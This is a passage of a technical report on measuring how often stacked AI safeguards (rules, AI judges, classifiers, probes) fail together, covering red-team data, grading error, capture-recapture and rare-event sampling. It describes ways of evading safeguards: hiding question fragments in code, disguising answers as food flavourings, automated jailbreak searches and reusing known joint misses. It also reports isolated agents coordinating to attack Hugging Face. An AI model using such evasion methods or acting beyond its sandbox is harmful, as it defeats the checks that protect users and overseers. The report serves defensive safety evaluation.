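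Pooling the three test sets also affects the result. The rules missed 53% of the actions in the set covering cloud systems and access control, and about 6% in each of the others. When one layer does badly on a set that another handles well, pooling can hide a tendency to fail together within each set. The pooled odds ratio for the rules and Opus was 0.86, meaning slightly fewer joint failures than independence would predict, but the within-set odds ratio was 2.18. Across the four rule-and-judge pairs, the within-set odds ratios ranged from 1.74 to 3.96. None differed significantly from 1, but they suggest that the near-zero correlation could depend on the mix of actions in the test.

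All three sets came from the project that developed the rules, so Yang also tested the rules and the Claude judges on 558 risky code snippets from another team. Every layer missed most of them. He rescaled n_mult so that 0 means complete dependence and 1 means independence. On this scale, the rule-and-judge pairs scored 0.43 to 0.49 on the outside snippets, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on his own data. They were no longer close to independent, but they were still less dependent than pairs of judges, which scored 0.11 to 0.19.

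A layer can also improve without improving the stack. Yang added rules for cloud systems, which reduced the rule set's overall miss rate by a fifth. The judges already caught every action that the new rules caught, so the number of joint misses stayed the same. The rules' correlations with the judges rose because the rules now had fewer misses but shared just as many of them. A designer could therefore wrongly conclude that the stack had got worse by looking only at φ, or that it had got better by looking only at the rule set's miss rate.

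### Errors that language models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied shared errors on multiple-choice questions, a task unrelated to blocking harmful requests. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Yang reports that models from different companies did so on a majority of such questions. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models with the same developer or base architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate. They suggest that models' errors become more alike as the models improve.

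This measure can't be converted into a joint failure rate for safeguards. It covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often both are wrong. Two models can also choose different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, whereas a safeguard can miss a harmful request in only one way. Kim and colleagues also note that some wrong answers are closer to being right, which could lead accurate models to make the same mistake, and that some questions are harder than others.

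Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, used a similarity measure that also accounts for shared correct answers and the probabilities models assign to their answers. It corrects for accuracy, since two very accurate models will often agree just by being right. According to Yang, they found that models which share more errors are worse at overseeing each other. This matters for a stack in which one model checks another's output, but it does not show how many harmful outputs both would miss.

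A more recent study gives an actual correlation. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, examined ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. They calculate that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for averaging correlated measurements gives nearly the same number:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

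In up to 28% of their comparisons between AI systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

The figure of 3.5 applies to averages and votes, so it is not comparable with Yang's multiplication-equivalent layers, which concern cases where every layer misses at once. Hossain and colleagues also found that errors most judges share affect a vote differently from errors concentrated in a small group, and the best voting method depends on which kind is more common.

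Different kinds of AI judge also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares general language models with two specialized models that grade work against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialized model's confident errors, even when told to avoid a suspected cause. An error here means a disagreement with human graders, so some of the overlap could reflect ambiguous cases or unwritten conventions. Yang's labels for dangerous actions could in principle contain similar mistakes, and two judges that both disagreed with a wrong label would then count as failing together.

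### Why the layers fail together

Yang, like Alotaibi and Ahmed, found strong dependence between some safeguard layers and advises against using separate failure rates to predict how a full stack will perform. Yang describes his judge results as reproducing the size of the correlations in the earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's work, but the similar numbers do not confirm each other because that version measured shared vulnerability to separate attacks, while Yang measured failures on the same input.

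Neither study established how much of the dependence comes from difficulty. Alotaibi and Ahmed's estimate was 71% for Vicuna but 34% for another model. Yang measured each action's difficulty by how many layers outside the pair missed it. Using only the other two judges, he attributed 54% of the excess joint misses to difficulty. When he included the rules, the share fell to 32%, because the rules' misses give little information about which actions are hard for an AI judge. If referrals to a human counted as misses, the two figures were 62% and 48%.

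Joint failures that remain after controlling for difficulty don't necessarily come from a shared weakness in how the layers work. Yang tested for one such weakness by checking whether encoded or indirect commands tend to fool two judges at once. These commands did so less often than others, but no pair of judges jointly missed more than three of them, too few to rule out much. In the earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the two probes still failed together after a correction for difficulty. When the researchers graded each response five times and used the majority verdict, two more pairs did too. When they set the thresholds on other data, the probes no longer showed this pattern, but a pair with different mechanisms still did. They concluded that their data could not settle the question.

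A layer that works in a different way may be more likely to catch what the others miss. To test this, Alotaibi and Ahmed included a text filter that uses no AI model, but it blocked almost nothing on Vicuna, so it could not provide the comparison. The evidence that different mechanisms help therefore comes mainly from Yang's one set of rules. Yang recommends choosing layers with different mechanisms and then testing the assembled stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed also recommend testing the assembled stack, but say their correlations are too imprecise to identify which layers are near-substitutes.

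### When the safeguards are strong

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which is the same size as Vicuna but refuses far more readily. The search succeeded against the bare model on about 15 of the 100 requests, compared with 74 for Vicuna. With so few successes, most of the comparisons became uninformative.

The correlations between runs against the bare model were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. Every pair of safeguards had a correlation within the range that this scatter allows. After two runs, the result had looked clear because no pair exceeded the bare model's 0.504, but that conclusion no longer held after the third run. The guard model let through about 1% of attempts, and the correlations between runs for which requests it failed on were −0.014, −0.010 and 0.704. With so few failures, a single request can cause a swing that large.

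The seven-layer stack did not fail in any of the 300 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the zero-failure bound puts its failure rate against this search below 1% at 95% confidence. But the attempts cover only 100 different requests. If repeated attacks on the same request always had the same result, the bound would be 3%.

Two other comparisons were still informative. Without the guard model, the assembled stack failed on 6.3% of attempts. The prediction from separate attacks was 1.3%, again too low. One of the probes blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, but most of those would not have worked on the bare model anyway, so the probe's failures had a correlation of 0.965 with the bare model's.

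From these results, Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that this kind of analysis is informative only where safeguards are weak. If a layer never fails in the test, its column contains only zeros and φ is undefined. If it fails once or twice, φ is defined but depends on those few cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed had predicted that φ would be undefined for most pairs on the better-aligned model, but only the guard model came close to never failing. How informative the analysis is therefore depends on how often each layer fails, which the strength of the underlying model affects but doesn't determine. They regard finding a measurement that stays informative for effective safeguards as an open problem.

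Yang had a similar difficulty with one of his test sets. Across 129 dangerous actions, none of the judges he used missed one that the rules also missed. That result is consistent with any joint failure rate from zero to 2.3%.

Estimating the joint failure rate of strong layers from data on weak ones requires assuming that some measure of dependence stays constant. Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of actions. The table shows how often two similar judges would both miss an action if each missed only 1%, calculated from Yang's counts under different assumptions.

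| What stays the same | Value for Haiku and Opus | Joint misses per million for two 1% layers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation (φ) | 0.43 | 4,400 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers | 1.32 | 2,300 |
| Odds ratio | 15.2 | 1,200 |
| Nothing, the layers fail independently | – | 100 |

The three estimates based on the measured dependence are 12 to 44 times the rate expected if the safeguards failed independently, and Yang's data give no reason to prefer one over another. Including the uncertainty in his counts, which the table omits, would widen the range. Even the lowest of the three rates is high enough to measure directly. Estimating it to within about 50% would take about 13,000 dangerous actions, 23 times as many as Yang used. Adaptive attacks would require many more prompts, because Alotaibi and Ahmed's search tried a median of 720 candidates for each request.

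## Can red-team and deployment data stand in for future use?

The trial counts assume that test inputs follow the operational profile, trials are independent, the tester recognises every failure and the system stays the same. Data on AI safeguards come mainly from red teams (people or programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses) and from logs of real use. Any of these assumptions can fail in such data.

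### Inputs that an attacker chooses

People who want harmful answers from a chatbot look for prompts that get past its safeguards, whereas the demands on a reactor's protection system don't depend on its weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on an earlier pair of safeguards at the AI company Anthropic. One classifier read the user's prompt and the other read only the model's answer. Attackers got past the first by scattering pieces of a harmful question through computer code, and past the second by telling the model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemicals food flavourings. Attackers who combine the two tricks cause joint failures deliberately, and the frequency of these failures can't be predicted from how often the classifiers fail together on ordinary harmful requests.

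The mix of attacks in a test can determine its result. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their safeguards on the same 100 harmful requests in three forms. The table shows the share of requests blocked by each of three safeguards when protecting the model Vicuna.

| Safeguard | Plain request | Request with a fixed string of odd text added | Fluent prompt from an automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
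| Probe of the model's middle layer | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% |

Suppose a stack has only the text filter and the probe. They would let through 5.5% of requests in a test split equally between plain requests and requests with the odd text. They would let through everything in a test of fluent prompts, leaving only the model's own refusals. An attacker who can write fluent prompts has no reason to use the other kinds.

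A second attack got past the guard model much more often than the one in the table. The first attack built its prompts by recombining sentences from a fixed pool of 30. It got past the guard model in 3% of attempts and tried a median of 720 candidates per request. In the second attack, a language model read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompts. It succeeded in 19% of attempts, with a median of 24 candidates. Against the bare model, however, the second attack was much weaker, succeeding in 22% of attempts compared with 74% for the first. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that the guard model recognises the recombined sentences as a jailbreak but not the rewritten requests, which appear harmless. They conclude that a safeguard's measured strength holds only for a particular combination of stack, attack and target model.

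An attacker can also reuse known failures. Two of Yang's AI judges missed the same 29 dangerous actions. An attacker who knew those 29 and had a use for one could send only that one.

### No success within a budget

Whether a search finds a way past a stack of safeguards depends on how thorough the search is. None of Alotaibi and Ahmed's 300 attempts got past the seven-layer stack around Llama-2. They report this as no successful attack found within their search budget, "not as a measured zero". The zero-failure bound can put an upper limit on the success rate of that search with that budget, but a longer or cleverer search has a different success rate.

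The search succeeded against the bare Llama-2 on about 15% of requests. A second search started from the first search's prompts, optimised a slightly different target, and attacked the model through the aggregator, the safeguard that runs several altered copies of each prompt. The resulting prompts worked for 42% of requests when Alotaibi and Ahmed tried them on the bare model. The model was the same, so the 15% reflected the limits of the first search.

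In red-team reports, developers mostly count effort and discoveries. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a program in which Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get past the safeguards on most questions in a field. The questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. This estimate may be too high because it relied partly on self-reported hours.

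Cunningham and colleagues used eight such questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them in at least half as much detail as a model without safeguards would give. They divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries the red team sent.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
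| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Two-stage version of the second system | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |

A rate of 19 per million queries doesn't mean that 19 in a million harmful requests would get through. Many of the queries were presumably failed drafts of the same attack, and anyone who learns of a successful attack can reuse it. If someone published one, the share of harmful requests that get through could rise suddenly while the red team's figure stayed the same.

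The counts are also small. The second system's rate is about half the first's, but if the two were equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the second's favour about 25% of the time. This figure is calculated from the counts and assumes that discoveries are independent. The two systems also protected different models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much.

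In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got their final system to give highly detailed answers to all eight questions. If every hour had the same chance of success, the zero-failure bound on the discovery rate would be one per 570 hours at 95% confidence. At that limit, a thousand people working ten hours each could find about 18. But the chance of success per hour varies between people. Nobody in the paid program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, while experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

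Hours are more useful as a measure of how much effort an attack takes. Red-teamers found four attacks that got the first system to answer all eight questions, and they reported that these took 27 hours on average. The only such attack on the second system took 100 hours.

### Repeated attempts at the same request

Alotaibi and Ahmed's 300 attempts on each stack consisted of three attempts at each of 100 requests. If one attempt at a request succeeds, the others probably will too, so the later attempts provide less new information. With m attempts per request, n attempts in total and a correlation r between attempts at the same request, the effective sample size is

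n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

Two runs of the attack on the bare Vicuna model had a correlation of 0.620. At that correlation, three attempts on each of 100 requests give about as much information about the average success rate as 134 independent attempts. Further repetition helps little, because the effective sample size can't exceed 100/0.620, or about 161, however many times the tester attacks the same 100 requests.

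The published 95% interval for the six-layer stack without the guard model is 51% to 62%, about the width expected from 300 independent attempts. With an effective sample of 134, the interval would run from about 49% to 66%. At that effective sample size, 300 attempts without a success would support an upper limit of about 2% instead of 1%. Both adjustments assume that attempts on these stacks are as strongly correlated as attempts on the bare model.

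Runs can also influence one another. Ladkin and Littlewood note that Linux leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up and uses it to generate random numbers, so one run can affect the next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents found a shared message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, so hundreds of runs can share one cause.

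### Grading errors

Alotaibi and Ahmed used an AI model to grade whether each answer was harmful. They sent it 6,474 pairs of identical calls, and its verdicts differed in 4.7% of the pairs. If every call were equally likely to depart from the grader's usual verdict, about 2.4% of calls would do so. At that rate, grading 10,000 answers that include one real joint failure would also produce about 240 false ones.

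Taking the majority of five verdicts, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did, would reduce this to between one and two false failures if the errors were independent. That is still more than the number of real failures. But the errors seem to cluster on borderline answers, where voting helps less. A human annotator reviewed 341 answers on which the five verdicts were split and agreed with the majority on only 56%, no better than chance.

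The grader's false alarms are easier to correct than its misses, because a person can recheck a few hundred flagged answers, while the missed failures are among thousands of answers that nobody rechecks. In a sample of 618 answers, the annotator judged 494 to be harmful, and the grader had flagged 69% of those. The sample consisted mostly of difficult cases, so the grader probably does better overall. If it did miss 31% of joint failures at random, a failure-free test would have to be about 1.45 times as long to make up for the misses.

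The grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second grader found 167 of those 240 harmful. Counting the refusals as safe answers would have lowered the measured success of the main attack by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards. In a test of a strong stack of safeguards, a grader that refuses to judge the most harmful answers could miss every failure.

Wrong labels in the test set can distort the results even more. Suppose two layers each miss 1% of harmful requests, independently, and let every harmless request through. If 1% of the requests labelled as harmful are really harmless, both layers will correctly let those through, and the tester will count them as joint failures. The measured joint failure rate is then about 1%, roughly 100 times the true rate, and the measured correlation (φ) is about 0.5 rather than 0.

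Label disagreements are common enough for this to matter. An independent annotator relabelled all 224 original cases in one of Yang's test sets and disagreed with 31 of the labels. The researchers who built the set discarded those cases. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but may also remove some of the hardest actions to judge, and layers are most likely to miss those together.

### Changes of model version

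Yang wanted Claude Opus 5 as one of his judges, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was a field in each response that named the model. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the set on cloud systems and access control but 32% of those in another set, so a difference in results between the two sets could come partly from the change of judge.

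Miss rates can differ a great deal between versions of the same model. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run. Results also depend on how the test is run. An older set of verdicts, recorded as coming from Sonnet 4.6, had more misses (38) but fewer false alarms on the 379 harmless actions (6, compared with 76 in the later run). Dependence between the judges changed much less than their individual miss rates.

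A change of version reduces the number of trials that count. If a stack passes 3,000 trials without a failure but half of them ran on an older model, only 1,500 tested the current version, and the upper limit on that version's failure rate is 0.2% instead of 0.1%. A tester who doesn't record the version can't make this correction. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a similar hidden dependence in conventional software. A developer assured assessors that a program didn't use GPS signals, but it malfunctioned soon after they switched on a GPS jammer.

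Even a fixed model can answer the same prompt in different ways. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts with settings that should have made the answers repeatable, and 6.3% of the answers changed. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, small differences in how the computer groups its work can change which one the model picks. This variation doesn't invalidate a trial count, which requires only a constant probability of failure, but it gives attackers a reason to retry. A prompt that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries.

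### The missing cell in deployment logs

Deployment logs record requests from real users, including real attackers, so they can represent actual use better than red-team data can. But a harmful request can be identified in the logs only if at least one layer caught it. Harmful requests that every layer missed look like ordinary traffic, so they can't be counted from the logs.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they count cases of a disease from two incomplete registers. A common solution is capture–recapture, which uses the overlap between the registers to estimate how many cases are in neither. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses it to estimate how many deaths were missing from both official and church records. If a cases are in both registers, b only in the first and c only in the second, and the registers are independent, the number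 missing from both is

x = bc / a

Suppose a log shows that both layers caught 8,000 harmful requests, the first alone caught 1,000 and the second alone caught 800. If the layers are independent, they both missed 1,000 × 800 / 8,000 = 100 requests. If they aren't, the number they both missed is 100 multiplied by the odds ratio.

| Odds ratio assumed | Missed by both | All harmful requests | Joint failure rate |
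|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 9,850 | 0.5% |
| 1 (independence) | 100 | 9,900 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 500 | 10,300 | 4.9% |
| 15 | 1,500 | 11,300 | 13.3% |

Every row fits the log exactly because the log supplies only three numbers and there are four unknowns: the number of harmful requests, the two layers' miss rates and the odds ratio. More traffic would make the three numbers more precise but would not show which row is right. An odds ratio of 15 is plausible, since Yang's counts for two of his AI judges give about that value.

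The estimate that assumes independence is probably too low for most stacks. In *The Czech Surveillance System for Invasive Pneumococcal Disease, 2008-2013*, an odds ratio above 1 indicates positive dependence, which makes capture–recapture underestimate the number of cases. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* attributes suspected dependence of this kind in French data to the hospital doctors who code diagnoses, because they often also report cases to the other registers. For safeguards, differences in difficulty between requests have the same effect. The Bohol researchers merged two of their sources because the sources were closely connected, and a developer could likewise treat two similar AI judges as one layer.

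A third layer gives information about the dependence between pairs, but the number of requests that all three missed is still unknown. *A three-source capture-recapture estimate of the number of new HIV diagnoses* explains that researchers with three sources can model the dependence between them but have to assume there is no three-way dependence. For three layers, this means that the odds ratio between any two is the same whether the third catches the request or misses it. This assumption fails badly in the earlier example, where three layers looked independent in pairs but all missed the same 100 requests in a million. The three-source formula would give an estimate of zero for the number of requests that got past all three.

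Many logs don't show how many requests both layers caught, because the output classifier normally doesn't run on prompts that the input filter blocked. In Anthropic's two-stage system, the second classifier runs only on the roughly 10% of traffic that the first one flags. To use capture–recapture, a developer would have to run both layers on all traffic, at least in the background, and check which flagged requests were harmful.

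Medical researchers also face this problem when they confirm a diagnosis only in patients who tested positive on at least one of two tests. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes several ways to handle the missing diagnoses, each of which adds an assumption. One such assumption is that the odds ratio between the tests is the same in sick and healthy people. For safeguards, this would mean that two layers' decisions are as strongly associated on harmful requests as on harmless ones. That is hard to defend, because attackers alter harmful requests, but not harmless ones, to fool the layers.

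### Auditing the traffic that got through

A developer can fill the missing cell by randomly sampling the requests that got through and checking how many were harmful. Suppose 10 million requests got through during the log period. If both layers missed 100 harmful requests, then one in 100,000 of the requests that got through was harmful, and if they missed 500, the rate was one in 20,000.

If an audit of 60,000 passed requests finds nothing harmful, the zero-failure bound rules out 500 or more misses at 95% confidence. But if there are actually 100 misses, the audit has only a 55% chance of finding nothing. An audit of 126,000 requests that allows up to two harmful ones supports the same claim and has about an 87% chance of succeeding if there are 100 misses. Estimating the number of misses to within about 50% requires auditing 300,000 requests if there are 500 misses and 1.5 million if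 there are 100.

A person spending a minute on each request would need 1,000 hours for the smallest of these audits and 25,000 for the largest, almost all of it on harmless requests. An AI grader would save most of that time. But if the grader misses the same requests as the safeguards, which is likely if they are similar models, even a very large audit could find no failures.

An audit's main advantage over capture–recapture is that it requires no assumption about how the layers fail together. But it describes only the traffic from one period, so if attackers discover a new method the following month, the developer has to take a new sample.

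### What an imperfect test can still show

A test that is too weak to establish a low failure rate can still reveal a high one. If an attack gets past every layer and a person confirms that the answer is harmful, the stack has failed, even if the prompt was unrepresentative. Alotaibi and Ahmed's six-layer stack failed in 57% of attempts against a search that only rearranged 30 stock sentences. An attacker with better methods could also use that search, so 57% is a reasonable minimum for what such an attacker could achieve. Yang found strong dependence between AI judges even though nobody had adapted the actions to the safeguards.

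Large differences also remain clear despite substantial grading error. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that their grader's inconsistency can't explain why the main attack succeeded in 74% of attempts against the bare model and 3% against the guard model. That inconsistency could explain some of the much smaller differences between the other six safeguards.

Developers can act on such findings without knowing the failure rate. After discovering the attacks that scattered a question through code or disguised the answer, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with one that reads the prompt and answer together.

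Using a single attack to choose between safeguards is riskier, because a different attack can reverse their ranking. Against the first automated attack, the guard model let through 3% of attempts, while a system prompt that encourages refusal let through 75%. Against the second, the guard model let through 19% and the system prompt 7%.

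## Can better methods estimate a joint failure rate from fewer trials?

Random testing is inefficient when failures are rare. If two layers each miss 1% of harmful requests and fail independently, estimating their joint failure rate to within 50% takes about 154,000 trials, of which only about 15 produce a joint failure. Statisticians have several ways to concentrate a test on the inputs most likely to make both layers fail, but most of these methods rely on an assumption about the inputs left out of the test.

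### Testing the second layer only on the first layer's misses

The joint failure rate equals the first layer's miss rate times the conditional miss rate. A tester can therefore run harmful requests through the input filter alone and send only its misses to the model and the output classifier. If the classifier catches all of 300 such misses, the conditional miss rate is below 1% at 95% confidence by the zero-failure bound. If the filter misses 1% of requests, the joint failure rate is below one in 10,000.

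Collecting 300 misses still takes about 30,000 requests, as many as a direct test of the same claim, but the model, the classifier and the grader then each handle 300 requests instead of 30,000. A person who spends a minute on each answer needs five hours instead of 500. This saving requires almost no assumptions, since a request that the filter blocks can't be a joint failure, and the classifier only has to treat each request as it would in use.

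The method doesn't make the claim easier to meet. If the layers are independent and each has a 1% miss rate, the chance of seeing no joint failures in 300 filter misses is only 5%. If φ is 0.1, the classifier misses about 11% of what the filter misses, and 300 filter misses are enough to estimate that share to within about a third of its value.

A developer can also reuse the 300 misses to test other classifiers. But a classifier tuned on those 300 requests may do much worse on the filter's other misses.

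Searching for requests that the filter misses would avoid most of the 30,000 runs, but a search finds some kinds of miss more easily than others. Suppose that 95% of the filter's misses in use are misspelt requests, which the classifier always catches, and 5% are requests that mix several languages, which it never catches. The true conditional miss rate is then 5%. A tester who searched only by misspelling words could find 300 misses with no joint failure and wrongly conclude that the rate is below 1%, while one who searched only by mixing languages would estimate it at 100%.

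If the tester knows both kinds and how common each is, a few dozen examples of each are enough. Weighting each kind's failure rate by its share in use gives 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1, or 5%.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling applies the same correction to every input. The tester draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are more common, then weights each failure by the input's probability in real use divided by its probability in the test.

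Suppose one harmful request in 1,000 is extremely long. Both layers miss the same 10% of long requests and never miss the same short one, so the joint failure rate is one in 10,000. If a tester makes half the test requests long, 1,000 trials will produce about 50 joint failures. Long requests are 500 times as common in the test as in use, so the tester counts each failure as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is 50/500 failures in 1,000 trials, or one in 10,000. Its 95% interval extends about 27% of the estimate in each direction. Getting within 50% would take about 300 trials, roughly 1/500 as many as random sampling needs.

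In general, if p(x) is the probability of input x in use and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimate from n trials is

(1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all the joint failures seen

The tester needs to know these ratios. If the tester assumed that one harmful request in 1,000 was long, but the true figure was one in 500, the estimate would be half what it should be. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that any method of searching for failures can serve as importance sampling if the tester can compute the ratios. This is hard for user requests, because attackers decide how common each kind of request is.

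### A route to failure that the test misses

Now suppose the layers have another weakness that the tester doesn't know about. One in 5,000 short requests mixes languages in a way that always gets past both layers. This triples the true joint failure rate to three in 10,000. The test of 1,000 requests still includes about 500 short ones, but there is a 90% chance that none of them mixes languages in this way. In that case, the estimate stays at about one in 10,000, with an interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.3 in 10,000, and the true rate is far outside it.

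In most of the remaining tests, exactly one such request appears. Short requests are about half as common in the test as in use, so that single failure has a weight of about 2, and the estimate rises to 21 in 10,000, seven times too high. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are correct when averaged over many tests, but a developer runs the test once and will probably get an answer that is too low and looks precise.

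*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), on testing safety-critical systems, includes a theorem about a case where failures occur in two separate regions and the test concentrates on one of them. The estimate settles below the true value while its apparent error stays small. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) adds that the results look the same as they would if the set of failures were smaller.

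Reweighting cannot correct for a kind of input that the test never draws. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025), which concerns how a model's predictions respond to changes in its input, samples uniformly by default, partly because the changes that expose failures may not be known in advance and could otherwise be missed.

One way to limit the weights is to draw a fixed share of the test inputs from the ordinary distribution. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to certify failure probabilities, and the limit on the weights makes a guarantee from a finite sample possible. The example above already has such a limit, since half its requests are short and no weight exceeds 2.

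But the protection depends on how many ordinary inputs the tester runs. After 500 short requests without a joint failure, the zero-failure bound still allows a joint failure rate of up to 0.6% among short requests, 60 times the tester's estimate for the whole stack. Lowering that limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 short requests without a joint failure. Importance sampling therefore greatly reduces the number of trials needed to estimate failures of a kind the tester knows about, but not the number needed to rule out other kinds.

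### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. It needs a score for how close an input comes to failing. Suppose each layer gives a request a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and blocks it if the score is 20 or more. A request gets past both layers when the higher of its two scores is below 20. The tester then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 harmful requests and keep the 100 with the lowest scores. Suppose these all score below 70.
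2. Copy the 100 and vary the copies at random until there are 1,000 different requests, rejecting any change that takes a request back to 70 or above.
3. Keep the lowest 100 again, which might now be below 45, and repeat until the level reaches 20.

If a tenth of the requests pass each of four levels, the joint failure rate is the product of the four conditional probabilities:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

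If the requests at each level are independent, about 550 per level, or 2,200 in all, would be enough to estimate this rate to within 50%. Random sampling would need 70 times as many, though the 2,200 excludes the runs used to vary the copies. Testing the classifier only on the filter's misses is a simple case of the same idea, with one level for each layer.

At each level, the variations have to match the mix of requests that would score below that level in actual use. Small edits may never turn a misspelt English request into one that mixes languages, so if the first 100 survivors include no mixed-language request, the later levels may never include one either, and the estimate will again be too low. The procedure also discards high-scoring requests early, even though some can be only a few words away from getting through.

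### Rare outputs of a single model

Wu and Hilton tried several such methods on small language models in 2024. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a given token (a word or part of one) as the most likely to come next, on random inputs from a specified distribution. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model and checked the estimates against results from 4.3 billion random inputs.

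Two forms of importance sampling did best. Another method split the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It treated the two parts as independent, and a developer makes a similar assumption when multiplying the failure rates of two layers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that uncorrelated parts need not be independent. They found that the method overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

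Parulekar and Liu applied multilevel splitting to the activations of the same models. On the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and so returned an estimate of zero. Splitting did this less often. Splitting's estimates were closer to the truth on average than the recombination method's, but their errors varied more between tokens. Some were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to a poor fit between the activations and the distribution they had assumed. The recombination method scored better when they penalized underestimates more than overestimates. A developer who wants to avoid overstating safety might also penalize underestimates more.

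Both studies used networks with at most four transformer blocks (the repeated units that make up a language model) and inputs whose tokens were independent of each other. Parulekar and Liu call their estimates diagnostic evidence rather than guarantees.

More recent work estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed request, since the same request can produce different answers. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is easy to calculate here because a language model assigns a probability to every answer it generates. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. They sampled from an altered version of each model that gave harmful answers more often, then reweighted the results. When Llama-3.1-8B produced only its most likely answer, that answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but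 74% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples.

Their estimates generally matched those from random sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, they could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The comparison is weakest for the rarest answers, because an answer that rare appears on average only once in 10,000 random samples. They also left out requests for which random sampling found nothing. One of their estimates is five in a trillion, which is too low to check by random sampling.

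That estimate applies to a single wording. The most harmful of 25 paraphrases of the same request had an estimated probability of 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times as high. A stack's joint failure rate averages over all the wordings people use, so even a perfect estimate for one wording is little help in estimating that rate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues tested importance sampling on rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). They trained an altered copy of the model to produce the event more often while keeping its outputs as close as possible to the original's. Most of their roughly 300 events were appearances of a particular token in the output, because the probability of such an event can also be calculated accurately from the model's next-token probabilities. Even outputs without the token contribute to that calculation, because the model assigns the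 token a probability at every step.

For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, with training included. After training, it needed 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the smaller of two models. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability on average. That is useful for distinguishing one in a million from one in a billion, but too coarse to show whether two safeguards fail together twice as often as they would if they failed independently. Yang and colleagues also warn that you cannot tell from the weights in a sample whether the sample has missed some ways the event can occur.

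None of these four studies tested its method on joint failures of several safeguards. The closest case is a small set of events that require several given tokens to appear in the same output. Each required token is a separate condition on one model's text, whereas a joint failure depends on how separate safeguards classify that text.

The approach could in principle work for a model and its output classifier. A harmful answer is a necessary condition for both to fail, so a tester could alter the model to give harmful answers more often, run the classifier on them and reweight its misses. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary condition in this way for an agent that gains permissions it shouldn't have and then deletes data. But the altered model may word its harmful answers differently from the original. If it rarely produces the kinds of answer that the classifier misses, the joint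 failure rate will look too low.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

A tester can also learn from requests that never produced a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each request's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows a given behavior. The highest of these probabilities in a small test can help predict the highest in a much larger set of requests.

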